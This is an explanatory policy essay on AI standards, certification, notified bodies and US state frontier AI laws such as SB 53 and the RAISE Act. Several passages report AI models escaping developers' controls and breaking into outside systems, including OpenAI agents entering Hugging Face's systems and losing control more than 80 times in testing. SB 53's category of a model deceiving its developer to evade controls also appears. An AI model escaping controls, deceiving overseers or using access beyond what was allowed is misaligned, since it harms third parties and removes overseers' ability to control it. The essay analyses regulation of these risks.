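So far the Commission has officially referenced only one European AI standard. EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* says it was intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management. But the first paragraph of Article 40, which grants the presumption, covers only the requirements for the AI system itself and the duties for general-purpose models, not Article 17. The second paragraph, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the Commission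 to request standards that help establish a presumption for providers' other duties, including those in Article 17. Lawmakers therefore probably meant a standard like EN 18286 to give the full presumption, though the first paragraph doesn't say so.

The standards for the systems themselves are further behind. DIN (2026), the German standards body, was collecting comments on the risk management draft until 11 November. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists a trustworthiness framework among 35 documents still in development.

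To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. Small groups of experts who were already active would also finish some drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that when the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation will be addressed in the next version. A trade union that finds a serious flaw during the consultation may therefore see companies rely on the flawed version until a new one replaces it.

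### Technical committees and fundamental rights

A standard for hiring tools may have to address how much worse a tool can treat one group than another. This is partly a question about rights, unlike how much weight a lift cable should hold, which engineers can agree on. Critics object to leaving such questions to unelected committees, to which companies can afford to send more experts than others can.

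The committee also includes groups such as the consumer organisation ANEC, which worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission can also write its own specifications if a standard neglects fundamental rights and no suitable one is expected. But outsiders need to know who argued for what. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

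The critics are right about the principle, but if the standards left the question out, each provider using internal control would answer it alone, rather than a parliament or a court. It would be reasonable for standards to specify how to measure a disparity and for public authorities to set the limit. Where authorities haven't set one, a standard could at least require providers to publish the limit they chose.

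### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can also hire a certifier to assess it against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. The certifier checks whether the company has an AI policy, puts named people in charge, assesses how its systems could affect people, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. The certifier usually reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between.

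An assessor visiting the hiring-tool company would ask who approved the 75% threshold, whether staff ran the tests and what they did when a version failed. The assessor would not have to run the tool on any CVs. A company could therefore pass or fail because of its records, regardless of how well its tool works.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. In 2026 its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The certificate was not a guarantee of how a particular model would behave, so the break-ins don't show that the certifier made a mistake.

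ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general standard for management system certifiers, for instance on what auditors need to know about AI. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. A customer who receives a certificate should ask whether the certifier is accredited and which parts of the company the certificate covers. Stricter rules for certifiers make a certificate better evidence of how a company manages AI, but it still doesn't show that the company's products were tested.

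**A certificate does not show that a company complies with the AI Act.** ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, and it lets an organisation set many of its own objectives. Smith explains that in EN 18286, quality means complying with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one part of a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A company that fully follows EN 18286 still has to show that each high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, though any records it kept for ISO/IEC 42001 may save it some work.

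The number of certificates would show only how widely certification has been adopted. To find out whether certification makes AI safer, researchers would need records of harm comparable to the pollution records used in studies of ISO 14001.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Europe's best-known failure of a notified body involved TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had hired. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone (Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017)). Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

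TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's documents described approved silicone, and its staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV did not test the implants or look at business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. If a company buys far less approved silicone than its implants need, some of them must contain something else.

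Courts disagreed about whether TÜV had to compensate patients. In 2013 a court in Toulon held it liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts rejected similar claims. The law firm CMS (2017) reports that a court in Frankenthal found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care to Schmitt, and that an appeal court agreed. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

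The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body's role is to protect the people who use the device, but it left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages from it (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). The Court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might be faulty. This gave notified bodies an incentive to check less, because they would then be less likely to find evidence they had to act on.

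Taylor Wessing (2017) asked whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, since each country would apply its own rules on liability. Later rulings did differ between countries. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The EU changed the law for medical devices more decisively. Its 2017 Medical Devices Regulation required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year, visit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of devices.

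The AI Act adopts only some of these lessons. Notified bodies must have liability insurance or state cover, can enter the provider's premises and may run extra tests during their periodic audits. But the Act's own procedure, in Annex VII, does not require surprise visits or set a minimum number of audits. AI in medical devices is better covered because its makers follow the medical device procedure.

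An AI company could copy PIP's fraud by showing the notified body a careful version of its system and selling customers a cheaper one. It would have no physical materials to hide, and could switch versions in minutes. The notified body could guard against this by using the product as an ordinary customer, without warning, and comparing the results with those of the certified version.

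## Making a company's own safety promises enforceable

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and a developer there can generally release a model without anyone's approval. But once the developer publishes a safety promise, that promise can be enforced under new state laws on frontier AI or under much older laws on deceptive advertising, contracts and negligence.

### Five ways a promise can bind

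| Route | What triggers it | Who enforces it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking its own published framework, misleading the public about it, or failing to publish or report | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | The state attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
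| Consumer law | A statement that misleads customers | Federal and state officials, sometimes customers | Court orders, refunds and fines |
| Contract | Breaking a term of the contract | The buyer | Cancellation and damages |
| Negligence | Carelessness that injures someone | The injured person | Compensation |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a company liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so breaking a voluntary promise in that document is now illegal. A company can redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but *section 22757.12* requires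 it to keep the full text for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's and California's rules on frameworks and model reports as identical. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

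### A developer promises a test and skips it

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before releasing any model, it will have specialists test the model's ability to help make biological weapons. The test takes 20 days. A rival launches a strong model, so the developer skips the test and releases its own model. In its report on the model, the developer states that it followed its framework.

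Under SB 53, this could be two violations, one for skipping the test and one for the false report, even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general could seek up to $2 million, though the company might avoid the second penalty by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If the model earns $5 million a day, waiting would have cost up to $100 million, so the penalty alone would not deter the company even if it was certain to be caught. The attorney general might also never find out. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

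**Consumer law** punishes companies more readily for false reports about safety than for skipping tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order about its privacy promises. States can often seek fines immediately. In California the maximum is normally $2,500 per violation, so a misleading sentence on a website could lead to a fine of up to $2,500 if a court counted it as one violation, or up to $2.5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million customers.

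A hospital could cancel and claim damages if its contract included the framework, but probably not otherwise. The federal government has a stronger remedy, because a supplier that knowingly lies about an important condition of payment can owe three times the government's loss. On a $40 million contract, that could reach $120 million, more than the company gained by skipping the test.

Negligence law applies only if someone is harmed. If a criminal used the model to make a toxin, victims could use the framework as evidence that the company knew of both the danger and a reasonable precaution. American courts generally let juries consider a company's breach of its own rules but don't treat it as proof of negligence. Victims would also have to show that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the company would then have added safeguards that stopped the criminal. This would be difficult,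 especially if other models could have given the same help.

An industry's code can also influence what counts as reasonable care, but a company can't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug companies did not supply radios.

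### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will test every model before release" risks a penalty each time it misses a test, but it would face almost no risk of one if it wrote "we assess biological risks where appropriate" instead.

In February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law was responsible, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added exceptions for competitors before California passed the law.

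SB 53 lists subjects that a company's framework must cover, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors. But according to a California Assembly analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version also required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53.

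*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a way for companies to avoid reporting. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule says how thorough these must be, it can do fewer or weaker assessments.

Minimum content rules can reduce both problems. A law might require every large developer to test a version of each model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The developer would have to do this before release and before wide internal use, and publish the date and result. Skipping the test would then be illegal whatever the company's framework said. The EU's code of practice sets some minimum content by naming four risks that every signatory must assess, though it lets companies set their own limits.

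A fixed list of tests would soon become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards formally, and criticised SB 53 for relying on an agency's annual report to suggest changes. New York's new office can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it may be able to clarify duties without waiting for legislators.

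Companies might also drop every promise that goes beyond the minimum. Legislators could discourage this by setting lower penalties for breaking extra promises than for missing the minimum, and by requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a promise. A withdrawn promise could still apply to models already in training.

In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed another answer, which he called enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, a regulator would approve them or send them back, and breaking an approved rule would be an offence. SB 53 lets companies write the rules and punishes breaches, but no official has to approve the rules first. Requiring approval would make it harder for companies to rely on vague promises, though the regulator would need enough experts to recognise a weak framework.

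### How officials had used these laws by December 2026

As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53. At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

At the same hearing, an official from the state's emergency services office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would often need a report to find out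 whether an incident met all these conditions.

This threshold resulted partly from compromise. The California Legislature's analysis lists changes that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

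On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

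| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experimental models escaped OpenAI's controls and entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledges this |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI told his office this; it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the break-in | Allegation |
| It misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies | Allegation |
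| It obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation |

The suit shows that officials can try to enforce safety statements without a special AI law. Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but he doesn't have to wait for an incident reportable under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants a court order to stop the practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the fines would total $400,000, so the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI.

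Before the suit, OpenAI said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring, and that the July incident had not affected customer data. The dispute over obstruction is partly about how much OpenAI disclosed. The state alleges that OpenAI gave it mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims are unproven.

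Private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties, so they mostly depend on older laws too. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and "negligent undertaking". Under the last of these, someone who takes on a task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A published safety promise could help show that a company took on such a task.

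Four non-profits went further in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of unfair competition. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the non-profits want to halt further development. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs in California can normally use this law only if the practice cost them money or property. A judge may also be reluctant to stop a whole industry's research under a general law on business practices.

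A lawsuit against Nike is a precedent for using California's consumer laws to challenge what a company says about its own conduct. The suit concerned Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and the state's Supreme Court let it proceed in 2002. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million without a trial, so the case never established whether the statements were false.

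### Legal protection for companies that pass an audit

Another way to encourage safety is to reward companies that agree to outside checks. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private organisations to certify AI products. A certified developer would have received immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill offered weaker protection, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could try to prove otherwise.

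The version that became law in September 2026 has no such safe harbour. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and if they do, they can't make payment depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for removing verifiers that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

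CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers, so the criteria will probably come too late for the auditors that companies must hire under the Joint Commitment.

Supporters of a safe harbour argue that few companies will volunteer for an audit that could produce evidence against them unless they get something in return. A safe harbour would also let developers know in advance which precautions are enough, so a jury couldn't set a stricter standard after an accident. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill for creating a predictable framework without heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators to be careful about who decides whether a company is making a good-faith effort.

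Immunity can remove the incentive to do anything the verifier doesn't require. Suppose a certified developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost other people $500 million. An extra safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves that chance, which prevents an average of $2.5 million of harm a year. A developer liable for the harm would buy the safeguard, but one with full immunity would save $1 million a year by skipping it. A presumption of reasonable care might have the same effect. If it meant that victims won only 30% of the time, the safeguard would save the developer an average of $750,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million it costs.

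A safe harbour would also give developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. If the verifier made a mistake, an injured person could be left without compensation, as some of the women with PIP implants were. The original bill made an exception for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but that exception wouldn't cover most accidents.

How much these objections matter depends on how often victims would win without a safe harbour. If causation is usually too hard to prove, a safe harbour takes little from victims but also gives developers little reward. A reasonable compromise would protect audited companies from punitive damages, which punish the defendant, but still let victims recover ordinary compensation. California's final law is more cautious, which is probably right while the state has no approved verifiers. The FTC can also act against unsafe or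 dishonest verifiers. In 2014 TRUSTe, the privacy certifier, agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had failed to carry out more than 1,000 yearly checks.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres described how fines, court orders and friendly advice can work together. They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because a regulator should use it most often. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

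| Step | Frontier AI in California | General-purpose AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Voluntary pledges and talks | The code of practice and informal talks |
| Warning | Investigations and subpoenas | Formal requests for information |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Criminal penalty | None under SB 53 | None under the AI Act |
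| Loss of permission to operate | No licence to revoke, though a court can order a company to stop unlawful practices | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |

Persuasion works better when a company knows the regulator can take harsher measures. Companies may ignore a regulator that can impose only a small fine, and a regulator whose only power is to shut companies down may never dare to use it. California has a large gap between its fine and any harsher sanction. The EU has severe sanctions but has so far mainly asked questions.

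Short and Toffel's study partly supports this approach, since factories kept their promises more often when they were closely monitored and less often after explicit threats. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise wanted the regulator to keep the most severe sanctions in reserve while trying persuasion.

The pyramid suits repeated, fairly small breaches, because the regulator can learn how a company responds before harm becomes serious. It works less well for catastrophic risks, because the first breach may kill people. For those risks, the regulator should be able to start near the top, for instance by stopping a release until the company completes a missing test. The regulator also needs to see what companies do. New York City's department made little use of its power to investigate hiring tools, so harsher penalties would not have changed much.

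### Whether voluntary codes delay laws or prepare them

Critics say voluntary codes delay legislation, while supporters say the codes show legislators what to require. The American record since 2023 provides some support for both views.

State laws borrowed from voluntary practice, since companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 made them compulsory. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public without a mandate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and laws in other states.

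But building on existing practice can limit a law to what companies already accept. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the final law does not require them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying.

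A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up California's policy by about two years. The delay from Governor Newsom's veto is easier to attribute to opposition from companies and politicians than to voluntary codes. Eight members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, calling the risks hypothetical. Companies' existing promises may have made the veto easier to defend, but there is no public evidence that he would have signed the bill without them.

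Federal attempts to override state laws are another reason for delay. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Jones Walker notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later. Three states have legislated despite this federal opposition.

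The federal government still had no comprehensive AI law in autumn 2026. In early August, the White House showed companies the final version of its framework for overseeing the most powerful models, which contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Joint Commitment followed in September, and it is too early to tell whether it will help or delay a federal law.

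Legislators also use voluntary promises when a law would take too long. In early September, the legislators who wrote California's and New York's frontier AI laws joined an Illinois legislator in asking companies for a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They wanted more from companies than the existing laws required.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for stricter rules later. That evidence depends on what companies report, and the law missed the most important incident of its first year. A legislature that starts with a code could make the move to stricter rules more likely by setting an expiry date for the code, requiring comparable reports before then, and deciding in advance which failures would lead to binding rules.
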